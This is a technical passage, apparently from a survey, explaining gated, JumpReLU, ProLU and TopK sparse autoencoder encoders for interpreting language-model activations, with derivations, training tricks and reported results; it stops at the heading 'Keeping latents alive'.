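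In the runs on Gemma-7B, the penalty affected only detection. For the residual stream at layer 20, raising λ from 0.0002 to 0.001 cut L0 from 123 to 8, while the relative reconstruction bias γ went from 1.01 to 1.00. A γ of 1 means that reconstructions are neither too short nor too long. As Shi and colleagues note, λ controls the number of firing latents only indirectly, so researchers have to try several values to get a particular L0.

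### Tying the two paths together

A full second encoder matrix adds 50% to the parameters of a plain autoencoder, which has one large matrix in the encoder and one in the decoder. With 32,768 latents and 2,048-dimensional activations, that is about 67 million extra parameters.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid most of this cost by making each latent's two paths read along the same direction. They define row i of the magnitude matrix as a multiple of row i of the gate matrix:

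$$(W_{\text{mag}})_{ij} = \exp(r_{\text{mag},i})\,(W_{\text{gate}})_{ij} .$$

The exponential keeps the multiple positive, so the two paths can't point in opposite directions. Each latent has only two more parameters than a plain one, the log-scale $r_{\text{mag},i}$ and a second bias, which adds 65,536 parameters to the autoencoder above.

The scale matters because the two paths need different slopes. In the previous section's toy example, the projection is near 2 when the feature is on. Suppose the gate's threshold is 1. The gate score, measured from 1, then reconstructs the feature best with a slope of 1.8, ignoring the L1 penalty, which would lower the slope. The magnitude, measured from 0, needs a slope of 1. Setting $\exp(r_{\text{mag}})$ to 1/1.8, or about 0.56, converts the gate's slope to the magnitude's.

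Tying weakens the separation in one respect. Since $W_{\text{mag}}$ is built from $W_{\text{gate}}$, all three terms of the loss train the shared direction. The L1 penalty no longer affects a magnitude's scale or offset, but it still influences the direction along which the magnitude is read. Wieciech and colleagues remove this influence in their variant by having the encoder read along the decoder's directions and blocking the gate's gradient from changing those directions.

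### Why the tied encoder is a JumpReLU

With tied weights, a gated encoder needs only one score per latent. Take one latent, write $\rho = \exp(r_{\text{mag}})$, and let $p = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$ be the projection that both paths share. The magnitude score is

$$z = \rho p + b_{\text{mag}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{z - b_{\text{mag}}}{\rho} .$$

The gate is open when $p + b_{\text{gate}} > 0$. Substituting for p and multiplying by ρ, which is positive and so preserves the inequality, gives

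$$z > b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}} .$$

Call the right-hand side θ. The latent's output is then

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[z > \theta]\;\text{ReLU}(z), \qquad \theta = b_{\text{mag}} - \exp(r_{\text{mag}})\, b_{\text{gate}} .$$

This function is called a JumpReLU. When θ is positive, it is zero for z up to θ, where it jumps to θ, and equals z above that. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later built encoders that train θ directly.

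For example, let the scale be 2, $b_{\text{gate}} = -1$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 0.5$. Then θ = 0.5 − 2 × (−1) = 2.5.

| Projection p | Gate score, p − 1 | Magnitude score, 2p + 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The firing boundary is at p = 1, and the magnitude origin, where the magnitude score is zero, is at p = −0.25. The distance between them is 1.25, which multiplied by the slope of 2 gives the jump of 2.5. This latent can therefore never output a value between 0 and 2.5. In a plain ReLU the distance is zero, so there is no jump.

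The loss does not force θ to be positive. If θ is zero, the gate opens exactly where the magnitude score becomes positive, so the gate has no effect and the output is a plain ReLU. If θ is negative, the gate opens before the magnitude score becomes positive, so it also has no effect on the output. With $b_{\text{mag}} = -3$ in the example, θ is −1 and the gate opens at p = 1, but the magnitude score is negative until p = 1.5, so the output is ReLU(2p − 3). The latent fires only when the projection passes both cut-offs, so the higher one is the firing boundary.

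In the comments on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' announcement, one reader asked whether the step function was necessary and proposed multiplying each ReLU output by a learned factor instead. Another asked whether $b_{\text{mag}}$ was necessary. Both simplifications can lead to the θ = 0 case, where the encoder is a rescaled ReLU on the gate score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected this encoder to perform somewhat worse than a plain autoencoder whose magnitudes are rescaled and shifted after training, because it lacks the shift. Shah's reason for keeping the step was that the L1 penalty "taints" the gate score, so the encoder should take as little information from it as possible, and detection requires only one bit.

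The jump causes problems when tracing circuits with gradients. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, estimates the effect of a change by adding up slopes along a path. If p rises from 0 to 2 in the example, the output rises from 0 to 4.5. But the slope is 0 until p = 1 and 2 after that, so the slopes add up to only 2 and leave out the jump of 2.5. Marks first thought that sampling enough points near the jump would solve this. Neel Nanda, another author, replied that a method that only takes derivatives can't detect a jump however finely it samples, and Marks agreed.

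### Which parts of the design matter

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested three changes to the design on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. For each change, they trained autoencoders at several sparsity levels and compared the trade-off curves of L0 against loss recovered.

| Change | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|
| Let the auxiliary term train the decoder | worse |
| Remove $r_{\text{mag}}$, so the two scores differ only by a constant | slightly worse |
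| Give the two paths fully separate weights | no gain, slightly worse |

The result for the unfrozen decoder supports the argument for confining the L1 penalty. When the decoder is unfrozen, the auxiliary term gives its directions two conflicting objectives, because they must work with shrunken gate scores as well as with the true magnitudes.

Freezing the decoder may not be essential, though. For their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B with a different penalty, which multiplies each gate score by the length of its decoder direction, so the lengths no longer have to be fixed at 1. In the same runs, they also unfroze the decoder. The trade-off was about as good as with the original loss, and they no longer needed resampling to prevent dead latents. With the original loss, around 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 despite resampling. Because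 they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show whether unfreezing did some harm that the new penalty offset.

More surprisingly, separate weights didn't help. They let a latent detect a feature along one direction and measure it along another, which allows firing regions that a tied latent can't have. If detection and measurement needed different directions, this extra freedom should have improved the results. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues first described tying as slightly beneficial, but their NeurIPS paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, concludes only that it does no harm. One small model is weak evidence for a general rule. The slight loss from untying may also reflect harder training, since the untied encoder can represent everything the tied one can.

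Tying keeps the compute needed to run the trained encoder almost as low as for a plain one, but training takes more. Each training step runs the encoder once and the decoder twice, the second time for the auxiliary term. That makes three large matrix multiplications instead of a plain autoencoder's two, or 50% more compute. Training time usually increases by much less, because much of it goes into running the language model to produce activations, or reading saved ones from disk.

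### Whether the shrinkage disappears

There is a simple reason to expect γ to be 1 in a fully trained gated autoencoder. Imagine multiplying all of latent i's magnitudes by a factor slightly above or below 1. When training has converged, no such change can lower the loss to first order. For a plain L1 autoencoder, this condition works out to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x)\big] .$$

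The right-hand side is positive, so on average the reconstruction is missing some of direction $d_i$ when the latent fires. In a gated autoencoder the penalty doesn't depend on the magnitudes, so the right-hand side is zero. Adding up this condition over all latents, and the matching one for $b_{\text{dec}}$, gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x] = \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2$, which is the definition of γ = 1.

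The measured values are consistent with this. The table compares gated autoencoders on Gemma-7B with plain ones at the same site and a similar L0, using results from Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

| Where the activations come from | Plain: L0 | Plain: γ | Gated: L0 | Gated: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 6 | 15 | 0.72 | 16 | 1.01 |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14 | 0.81 | 13 | 1.00 |
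| Residual stream, layer 20 | 10 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.00 |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 57 | 0.89 | 54 | 1.00 |

Of the 88 gated runs listed for Gemma-7B, 77 have a γ between 0.98 and 1.02. The other 11 all have either fewer than 3 active latents per token or more than 95. On Pythia-2.8B, γ is between 0.985 and 1.012 in all 54 runs.

Most of the exceptions are small, but two are large. On the residual stream at layer 6, a run with an L0 of 285 has a γ of 2.56, and one with an L0 of 801 has a γ of 1.27. Dead latents can't explain these values, since 85% and 92% of the latents were alive. The run with the γ of 2.56 also recovered 99.6% of the language model's loss, which would be strange if most of its reconstructions were two and a half times too long. γ weights inputs by their squared length, so a few very large activations may account for the high value.

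Marks discovered that the formula for γ in the first version of the paper was wrong. Correcting it made little difference to these conclusions because the two formulas agree when γ is 1.

A γ of 1 shows only that the magnitudes are right on average. The convergence argument holds no matter which latents fire, so a gated autoencoder that detects the wrong features would also reach 1. For example, γ was within 0.01 of 1 in every gated run on the MLP outputs of Gemma-7B's layer 27, even though only 4% to 6% of the latents were alive.

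### Gating since 2024

Around the same time as the gated paper, Glen Taggart proposed a similar thresholded activation in *ProLU a nonlinearity for sparse autoencoders* (2024). ProLU has no auxiliary task and trains through the jump with synthetic gradients, which are hand-picked replacements for the missing slope. Researchers have since applied gating beyond language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares gated autoencoders with ReLU and TopK ones on vision models. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses a gated autoencoder to break down an image model's responses to pictures of patients' neurons. It starts the gate biases at +0.1 so that all latents receive updates early in training, and its auxiliary path trains only a subset of the inactive latents.

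Ordinary gated latents can't be negative, so a feature with two opposite directions, such as pressure that is too high or too low, needs two of them. In 2026, Wieciech and colleagues introduced a sign-aware gate that lets one latent represent both. The latent is positive when its gate score is above an upper threshold, negative when the score is below a lower one, and off in between. Both signs use the same decoder direction. On two language models, they compared sign-aware autoencoders with ordinary gated ones that had twice as many latents. At an L0 of 64, the share of variance explained ranged from 0.008 lower to 0.022 higher in the sign-aware autoencoders. Their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

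The saving mostly doesn't come from pairing meaningful opposites. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely name the meanings of a latent's two sides as opposites, and near-opposite pairs of ordinary gated latents did no better. When one latent holds two unrelated features whose directions are perpendicular and equally important, the best shared direction captures only half of their combined squared length. The design can also be unstable. With the full number of latents, some runs on one model's residual stream collapsed and reconstructed the activations worse than a constant would, though no run collapsed when the training procedure also reset the thresholds of dead latents.

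## JumpReLU encoders: a learned threshold for each latent

A gated encoder with tied weights computes a JumpReLU, but training it requires an L1 penalty and a second reconstruction. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped both. They made each latent's threshold a separate parameter and trained it with a penalty on the number of latents that fire.

### The function and its loss

Each latent computes one score $z_i$, as in a plain encoder. Its output is then

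$$f_i(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\theta_i$ is positive. The firing boundary is the hyperplane where $z_i = \theta_i$, and the magnitude origin is the parallel hyperplane where $z_i = 0$. This costs one extra parameter per latent.

A plain ReLU with its bias lowered by $\theta_i$ fires on the same inputs as the JumpReLU but outputs $z_i - \theta_i$ instead of $z_i$. With a threshold of 1, a score of 3 becomes 2 under this ReLU and stays 3 under the JumpReLU.

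The training loss is the squared error plus λ times L0:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathbb{1}[z_i > \theta_i] .$$

The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every latent that fires, whatever its magnitude, so shrinking a magnitude without turning the latent off doesn't lower the penalty. Rescaling the decoder directions doesn't change L0 either, so their length no longer has to be fixed. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still held it at 1, but later found that the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity was the same without this constraint.

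### The best threshold for perpendicular directions

As with the L1 penalty, the loss is easiest to solve when the decoder directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, and each latent reads along its own direction. The loss again splits into one piece per latent:

$$(z_i - f_i)^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[f_i > 0] .$$

If the latent fires, the best output is $z_i$ itself, which leaves no error and costs λ. If it stays off, the cost is $z_i^2$. Firing is therefore worthwhile when $z_i$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and the best encoder is a JumpReLU with

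$$\theta_i = \sqrt{\lambda} .$$

This is hard thresholding, and in this case the resulting code minimizes the loss. The table compares it with the soft thresholding that an L1 penalty produces, with λ = 1 for both.

| Score | Best output, L1 penalty | Best output, L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

With λ = 1, the cut-off is ½ under the L1 penalty and 1 under the L0 penalty. Raising the L1 cut-off to 1 would require λ = 2, which would also subtract 1 from every surviving score.

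Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, obtain both rules from a standard method for sparse coding. The method starts with all magnitudes at zero and repeats two operations. It first adjusts the magnitudes to reduce the reconstruction error, and then applies a proximal operator, which accounts for the penalty. For a penalty r, the proximal operator replaces a vector u with

$$\text{prox}_r(u) = \arg\min_v \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - u \rVert^2 + r(v) ,$$

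the vector that best balances staying close to u against a low penalty. With a step size of 1, the first round gives $\text{prox}(D^\top(x - b_{\text{dec}}))$, where the columns of D are the decoder directions. Replacing $D^\top$ and the constant with learned weights turns this into a sparse autoencoder's encoder. If the magnitudes can't be negative, the proximal operator of an L1 penalty is a shifted ReLU and that of an L0 penalty is a JumpReLU. Zhu and colleagues put the JumpReLU's threshold at $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ because their loss halves the squared error.

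On this account, an encoder carries out only the first round of a longer calculation. One round is enough when the directions are perpendicular, but not when they overlap. In the earlier example, three directions lie at 120° to one another and $x = d_1 + d_2$. The scores are ½, ½ and −1, so a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 activates the correct two latents, but at half their true magnitudes. A second round would raise both magnitudes to ¾, and a third to ⅞. Removing the penalty's bias therefore doesn't remove the errors caused by overlap.

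The non-negativity constraint is a separate choice. Without it, the L0 penalty would keep large negative scores as well as large positive ones. The BiJumpReLU encoder in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) keeps both, using learned thresholds for positive and negative scores, much like the sign-aware gate.

### Why the threshold is hard to train

Suppose a latent has scores of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0 on four inputs, and the threshold θ and the penalty per activation λ are both 1. The latent is off for the first two inputs, which adds 0.16 + 0.81 to the squared error, and fires on the other two, which adds 2 to the penalty. The total loss is 2.97, and it stays the same for any threshold between 0.9 and 1.3. Once the threshold passes 1.3, the loss jumps to 3.66. Because the loss is constant between jumps, its gradient with respect to θ is zero there, so gradient descent has no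 signal for adjusting the threshold.

Averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, however, the steps blend into a smooth curve. Suppose θ rises by a tiny amount δ. This changes the output only on inputs whose scores lie between θ and θ + δ, which are a fraction $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of all inputs, where p is the probability density of the score. On each of these inputs the latent switches off, so the penalty falls by λ and the squared error changes by some amount $I$. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

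$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[ I_i(x) \,\big|\, z_i = \theta_i \big] - \lambda \Big)\, p_i(\theta_i) ,$$

with

$$I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

At the boundary, $\hat{x}$ includes half of the latent's contribution. With this convention, $I_i$ is exactly the reduction in squared error when the latent fires.

The bracket compares the average reduction in reconstruction error from a borderline firing with the sparsity penalty λ. If the reduction is larger than λ, gradient descent lowers the threshold so that the latent fires more often, and if it is smaller, gradient descent raises the threshold. The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how many inputs are borderline, and so how many firings a small change in the threshold adds or removes. For perpendicular directions, a borderline firing reduces the error by $\theta_i^2$,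 so the threshold settles where $\theta_i^2 = \lambda$, as before.

The same formula explains why different latents need different thresholds even though they share one λ. Suppose that among inputs with a score right at the threshold, a share q really contain the feature, in the amount the score indicates. On the rest, the score is interference from features that other latents already reconstruct. A true firing saves $\theta^2$ and a false one adds $\theta^2$ to the error, so the average saving is $(2q - 1)\theta^2$. The threshold settles where

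$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2q - 1}} .$$

The threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ if q is 1 and 41% higher if q is 0.75. If q is ½ or less, borderline firings don't reduce the error on average, and any penalty pushes the threshold up. Because q depends on θ, this gives a condition for the resting point but not a way to compute it directly. More interference therefore raises a latent's threshold without reducing the magnitudes that pass it.

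### The straight-through estimator

Training with this derivative requires estimating it from a batch of inputs. Almost no input has a score exactly equal to the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use inputs whose scores fall within a window of width ε centred on the threshold. They leave the encoder's output unchanged but substitute chosen values for the missing slopes with respect to θ. Within the window, the slope is −1/ε for the step function in the penalty and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU. Outside it, both slopes are zero. These substitutes are called straight-through estimators.

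With these slopes, the average gradient over N inputs is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{x \,\text{in window}} \big( I_i(x) - \lambda \big) .$$

The substitute slopes give a kernel density estimate of how the expected loss changes with θ. Kernel density estimation normally estimates the density at a point by counting the samples in a small window around it, then dividing by N and the width of the window. Here each sample is also weighted by $I_i(x) - \lambda$, so the sum estimates the whole derivative, including the density.

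The width of the window involves a compromise. For one latent with perpendicular directions, θ = 1.2, λ = 1 and a score density of 0.3 throughout the area around the threshold, the true derivative is (1.44 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.132. With 10,000 inputs, the estimator behaves as follows.

| Window width ε | Inputs in the window | Average estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
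| 0.1 | 300 | 0.123 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.131 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.132 | 0.26 |

A wide window gives a stable but biased estimate, because it includes inputs that are not borderline. Narrowing the window removes nearly all of this bias, but leaves so few inputs inside it that the estimate often has the wrong sign. Many noisy steps can still average out to the right direction.

The right window width, ε, depends on the scale of the activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescale them to have a mean squared length of 1 and find that ε = 0.001 works well across models, layers and sites. If 75 perpendicular latents contributed equally to an activation of length 1, each would have a magnitude of about 0.115, so the window is less than 1% of that magnitude. The shape of the window seems to matter little, since triangular and Gaussian weightings gave similar results to a flat one. Many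 later researchers have kept ε = 0.001, including Zhu and colleagues, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses it in its experiments. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models, lists having to choose ε as a drawback of the method.

A narrow window is a particular problem for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000, its magnitudes are spread evenly over a range of 0.1, and scores just below the threshold are equally dense. Then only about one token in 100,000 falls in the window. With Rajamanoharan and colleagues' batches of 4,096 tokens, the threshold gets a gradient about once every 24 batches.

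Thresholds also change slowly. The Adam optimiser updates the logarithm of θ, which keeps θ positive. Each step changes this logarithm by roughly the learning rate, or less if the gradients are noisy. At the learning rate of 0.00007 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, a threshold needs at least 33,000 steps, or about 135 million tokens, to rise tenfold. That is a small part of their 8 billion training tokens, but it could take up all of a shorter run.

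The thresholds were hard to train in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), which used JumpReLU in an adapter that steers a language model through sparse features. They trained effectively only in full 32-bit precision and at a learning rate about a thousand times the highest rate that worked for the adapter's main weights. Even then, the JumpReLU adapter did no better than one with an L1 penalty, although tuning was limited.

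### What the L0 term leaves alone

In the original method, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The step function's substitute slope applies to θ but not to the score, so the encoder's weights and biases and the decoder are trained only to reconstruct the input.

This goes further than the tied gated encoder, where the L1 penalty still influences the direction both paths share. It also rules out systematic shrinkage in a fully trained autoencoder, for the same reason as in a gated one.

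The drawback is that the encoder's weights get no direct training signal about detection. Rotating $w_i$ slightly might stop a latent from firing on many inputs that don't contain its feature, but the L0 term gives $w_i$ no gradient. The gradient from the reconstruction error also omits the effect of inputs crossing the threshold, because the JumpReLU's slope with respect to the score is 1 when the latent fires and 0 when it doesn't. Training therefore adjusts the weights only to improve magnitudes on inputs where the latent already fires, and borderline inputs affect only the threshold.

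A latent can also get stuck if all its scores fall below the window, because its encoder weights and threshold then get no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents even without resampling. They started the thresholds at only 0.001 and increased λ gradually over the first 10,000 steps, so latents had time to become useful before the penalty reached full strength.

### ProLU

Glen Taggart had already trained an encoder with a separate threshold a few months earlier. The activation in *ProLU a nonlinearity for sparse autoencoders* takes a score m, which has no bias of its own, and a learned number b:

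$$\text{ProLU}(m, b) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m > 0 \text{ and } m + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function is a JumpReLU with a threshold of −b when b is negative, and a plain ReLU when b is positive. Taggart recalls that most of the learned values of b were negative.

Taggart wanted the output to scale with the input. If x moves twice as far from $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the same direction, a ProLU latent that was already firing doubles its output. A ReLU latent with a negative bias more than doubles its output, because the bias subtracts the same constant at both distances. A JumpReLU latent has a bias as well as a threshold, so it can learn this scaling, but training doesn't guarantee it.

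ProLU has the same missing slope as JumpReLU, and Taggart tried two replacements. The first copies the ReLU and gives b a slope of 1 whenever the latent fires. The second gives b a slope of m and changes the slope for m from 1 to 1 + m. Taggart found the second by experiment and only later derived it from a straight-through estimator.

Unlike the gradient of the expected loss, both replacements adjust the threshold on every input that makes the latent fire, however strongly, and never on inputs just below the threshold. A small change in the threshold affects only borderline inputs. ProLU also kept the L1 penalty, so its magnitudes were still subject to shrinkage.

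ProLU still gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than plain autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Taggart suspected that the improvement might come less from the consistent scaling than from the invented gradients, which perhaps happened to favour a lower L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their comparison because Gao and colleagues had already found that it reconstructed activations less well than gated and TopK encoders.

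The activation function is older than either method. A commenter on Taggart's post pointed out that their paper on zero-bias autoencoders had introduced nearly the same function, called TRec, ten years earlier. Taggart replied that the new parts were a separate threshold for each latent and a way to learn it.

### Aiming for a chosen L0

With the basic loss, the researcher chooses λ and finds out afterwards how many latents fire. Because the straight-through estimator can handle other functions of the count, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty with a target:

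$$\lambda \left( \frac{\text{L0}(x)}{\text{L0}_{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2 .$$

With this penalty, the effect of switching off a latent depends on how many others are active, rather than being fixed. Suppose the target is 64 and λ is 1. If 80 latents are active on an input, switching one off lowers the penalty by about 0.008. If only 50 are active, switching one off raises it by about 0.007, so the penalty pushes the thresholds down. As written, the penalty applies to each input separately, so it also discourages large differences between inputs in the number of active latents.

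On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, autoencoders trained with this penalty ended up close to their L0 targets and had similar fidelity to those trained with the basic loss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, used this kind of target for autoencoders trained on medical text, with ε = 0.001. The penalty pulls L0 towards the target but doesn't guarantee that L0 reaches it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a target of 256 but added random noise to the scores before applying the threshold. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed scores below their thresholds faster than the thresholds could fall.

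Google DeepMind also used a quadratic L0 penalty for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of JumpReLU autoencoders trained on every layer of the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team added a second penalty to prevent latents from firing on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU autoencoders than in gated ones, though never more than 0.06% of all latents. One possible reason is that the L0 penalty is the same for strong and weak activations, so it penalizes a latent that fires both strongly and often less than an L1 penalty would.

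### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a different way to train JumpReLU autoencoders. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, replace the count of firing latents with

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big( 4\, f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \big) .$$

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For a decoder direction of length 1, magnitudes of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 add 0.38, 0.96 and 0.999 to the sum. Conerly and colleagues scale the activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 60 for the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 9B, so many magnitudes are well above 1. For those, the penalty practically counts active latents and causes almost no shrinkage.

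Unlike a count, tanh has a slope with respect to the magnitude, so the penalty can train the encoder's weights and biases as well as the thresholds. It also discourages weak activations directly. Conerly and colleagues say they let gradients flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters. They don't derive the resulting gradient from the expected loss, and they note they haven't extensively tested each choice in the recipe.

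Their window is also about 33 times as wide as the original. They use ε = 2, which for 3,584-dimensional activations corresponds to about 0.033 on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' scale. At that width, the rare latent in the earlier example would get a threshold gradient from more than one token per batch of 4,096 on average, instead of one token every 24 batches.

A further term helps latents that don't fire. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give, it is

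$$\lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

When a latent's score is below its threshold, this term pushes the score up and the threshold down, so even a latent that never fires gets a gradient. The formula in Anthropic's update has the output $f_i$ in place of $z_i$, but the output of a latent that doesn't fire is zero, which would leave its encoder weights without a gradient. The term acts on nearly every latent for every input, so its coefficient must be very small. Conerly and colleagues use 0.000003 and report that the term greatly reduces the number of dead latents.

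Conerly and colleagues also start training with a very dense code, setting the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. They then increase $\lambda_S$ from zero over the whole of training. An experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggests that going from dense to sparse is safer than the reverse. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders, whose L0 they could set directly, on artificial data in which 11 features were present on average. The autoencoder learned the correct features when L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, but many features were still wrong at the end when L0 rose from 2 to 11.

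### Settling near the true L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used Anthropic's recipe on the same kind of data, which has 50 features with perpendicular directions. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders with many values of $\lambda_S$. L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of $\lambda_S$, rather than changing linearly with the penalty.

The likely reason is a gap in the scores. A latent that has learned one of these directions correctly has a score of zero when the feature is absent and usually well above zero when it is present. Any threshold inside the gap gives the same on/off code, so changing the penalty has little effect on L0 until the threshold reaches the scores of real instances. In a language model, interference fills the gap, so there is less reason to expect L0 to settle at a particular value.

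The gap also shows why a very narrow window can fail on artificial data. If no scores lie near the threshold, the threshold gets no gradient and stays where it is, even if it started in a bad place. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) returned to the original method for a larger set of artificial data, but raised both ε and the initial threshold to 1.0. Its activations have an average length of 28, so this window is about 36 times as wide as the original, relative to the data. It also adjusted λ automatically during training to reach a chosen L0. The original method worked with these changes, which suggests that the wider window explains a good part of why Anthropic's recipe is easier to train, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

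Some evidence suggests that separate thresholds also help on real models. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK, which uses one threshold for all latents after training, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They tested how well a simple classifier could recognise labelled properties of text from only 16 latents. The two performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. At an L0 of 750, the BatchTopK autoencoder showed signs that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. They suspect that JumpReLU avoids part of this problem because each latent can keep its threshold near the right value even when the average L0 is too high.

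## TopK and BatchTopK encoders: detection by ranking

For each input, a TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly by setting k. It doesn't need the learned thresholds of a JumpReLU encoder or the sparsity penalty that keeps them high. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule for small image datasets, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

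### A threshold that moves with the input

Let τ(x) be the (k+1)-th largest score on input x. Leaving ties aside, the output of latent i is

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \tau(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

TopK follows the JumpReLU formula with one threshold for all latents, recomputed for every input. Makhzani and Frey describe one way to implement it, using ReLU units whose thresholds are adjusted until only k units remain active. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to zero out any negative scores among the k largest. Those scores are almost always positive, so the ReLU made no visible difference to training.

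With k = 2 and scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the threshold is 3 and the outputs are 5, 4, 0 and 0. Like JumpReLU, TopK doesn't subtract the threshold from the scores that pass it, so making the code sparser doesn't shrink the remaining magnitudes.

The output jumps when two latents swap places at the cut-off. If the second and third scores are 3.01 and 2.99, a tiny change in x can replace about 3 units of one decoder direction with about 3 units of another.

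### Training without a penalty

The main training loss is the squared error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. At most k latents can fire, so the loss needs no extra term to limit L0, and reducing a latent's magnitude lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction. The decoder vectors don't need a fixed length either, but Gao and colleagues kept them at length 1 because it slightly reduced the error.

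The slope of a latent's output with respect to its score is 1 if it is among the top k and 0 if it is not. Gradients from the reconstruction therefore reach only the latents that fired. For each of these, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the score is

$$-2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) .$$

Gradient descent raises the score when the reconstruction contains too little of direction $d_i$ and lowers it when there is too much. Once training converges, these corrections cancel out, so the magnitudes are right on average, as in a gated encoder.

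The gradient doesn't reflect how changing the ranking would affect the error. Suppose that replacing the latent in place k with the one in place k + 1 would halve the error. A small change in either score leaves their order the same, so the gradient doesn't reflect this improvement. The straight-through estimator for JumpReLU has a term for such borderline cases, but TopK has no equivalent. As a result, a latent that wrongly stays off gets no correction on that input, whereas one that fires when its feature is absent usually adds too much of its direction, so training lowers its score.

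Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by searching for the best magnitudes while keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed. In ReLU autoencoders, the search raised the magnitudes on average. In TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and had no consistent direction. Bal later applied the same test to synthetic data.

The search noticeably reduced the error for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, so the TopK magnitudes were also imperfect, though not systematically too small. It closed only part of the gap between the two. The rest must come from which latents fire and which directions the autoencoder has learned.

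Makhzani and Frey's derivation of the method suggests why the magnitudes are imperfect. They start from a sparse-coding algorithm that repeatedly selects the k directions with the largest scores, then solves for the magnitudes that best reconstruct x from those directions. This algorithm fully separates detection from measurement. The autoencoder selects directions only once and uses their scores as magnitudes, relying on training to make them good approximations.

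In the earlier example of three directions at 120° to one another, TopK with k = 2 halves the magnitudes for the input $d_1 + d_2$, as a JumpReLU does. Solving for the magnitudes instead would give exactly 1 and 1.

### Keeping latents alive

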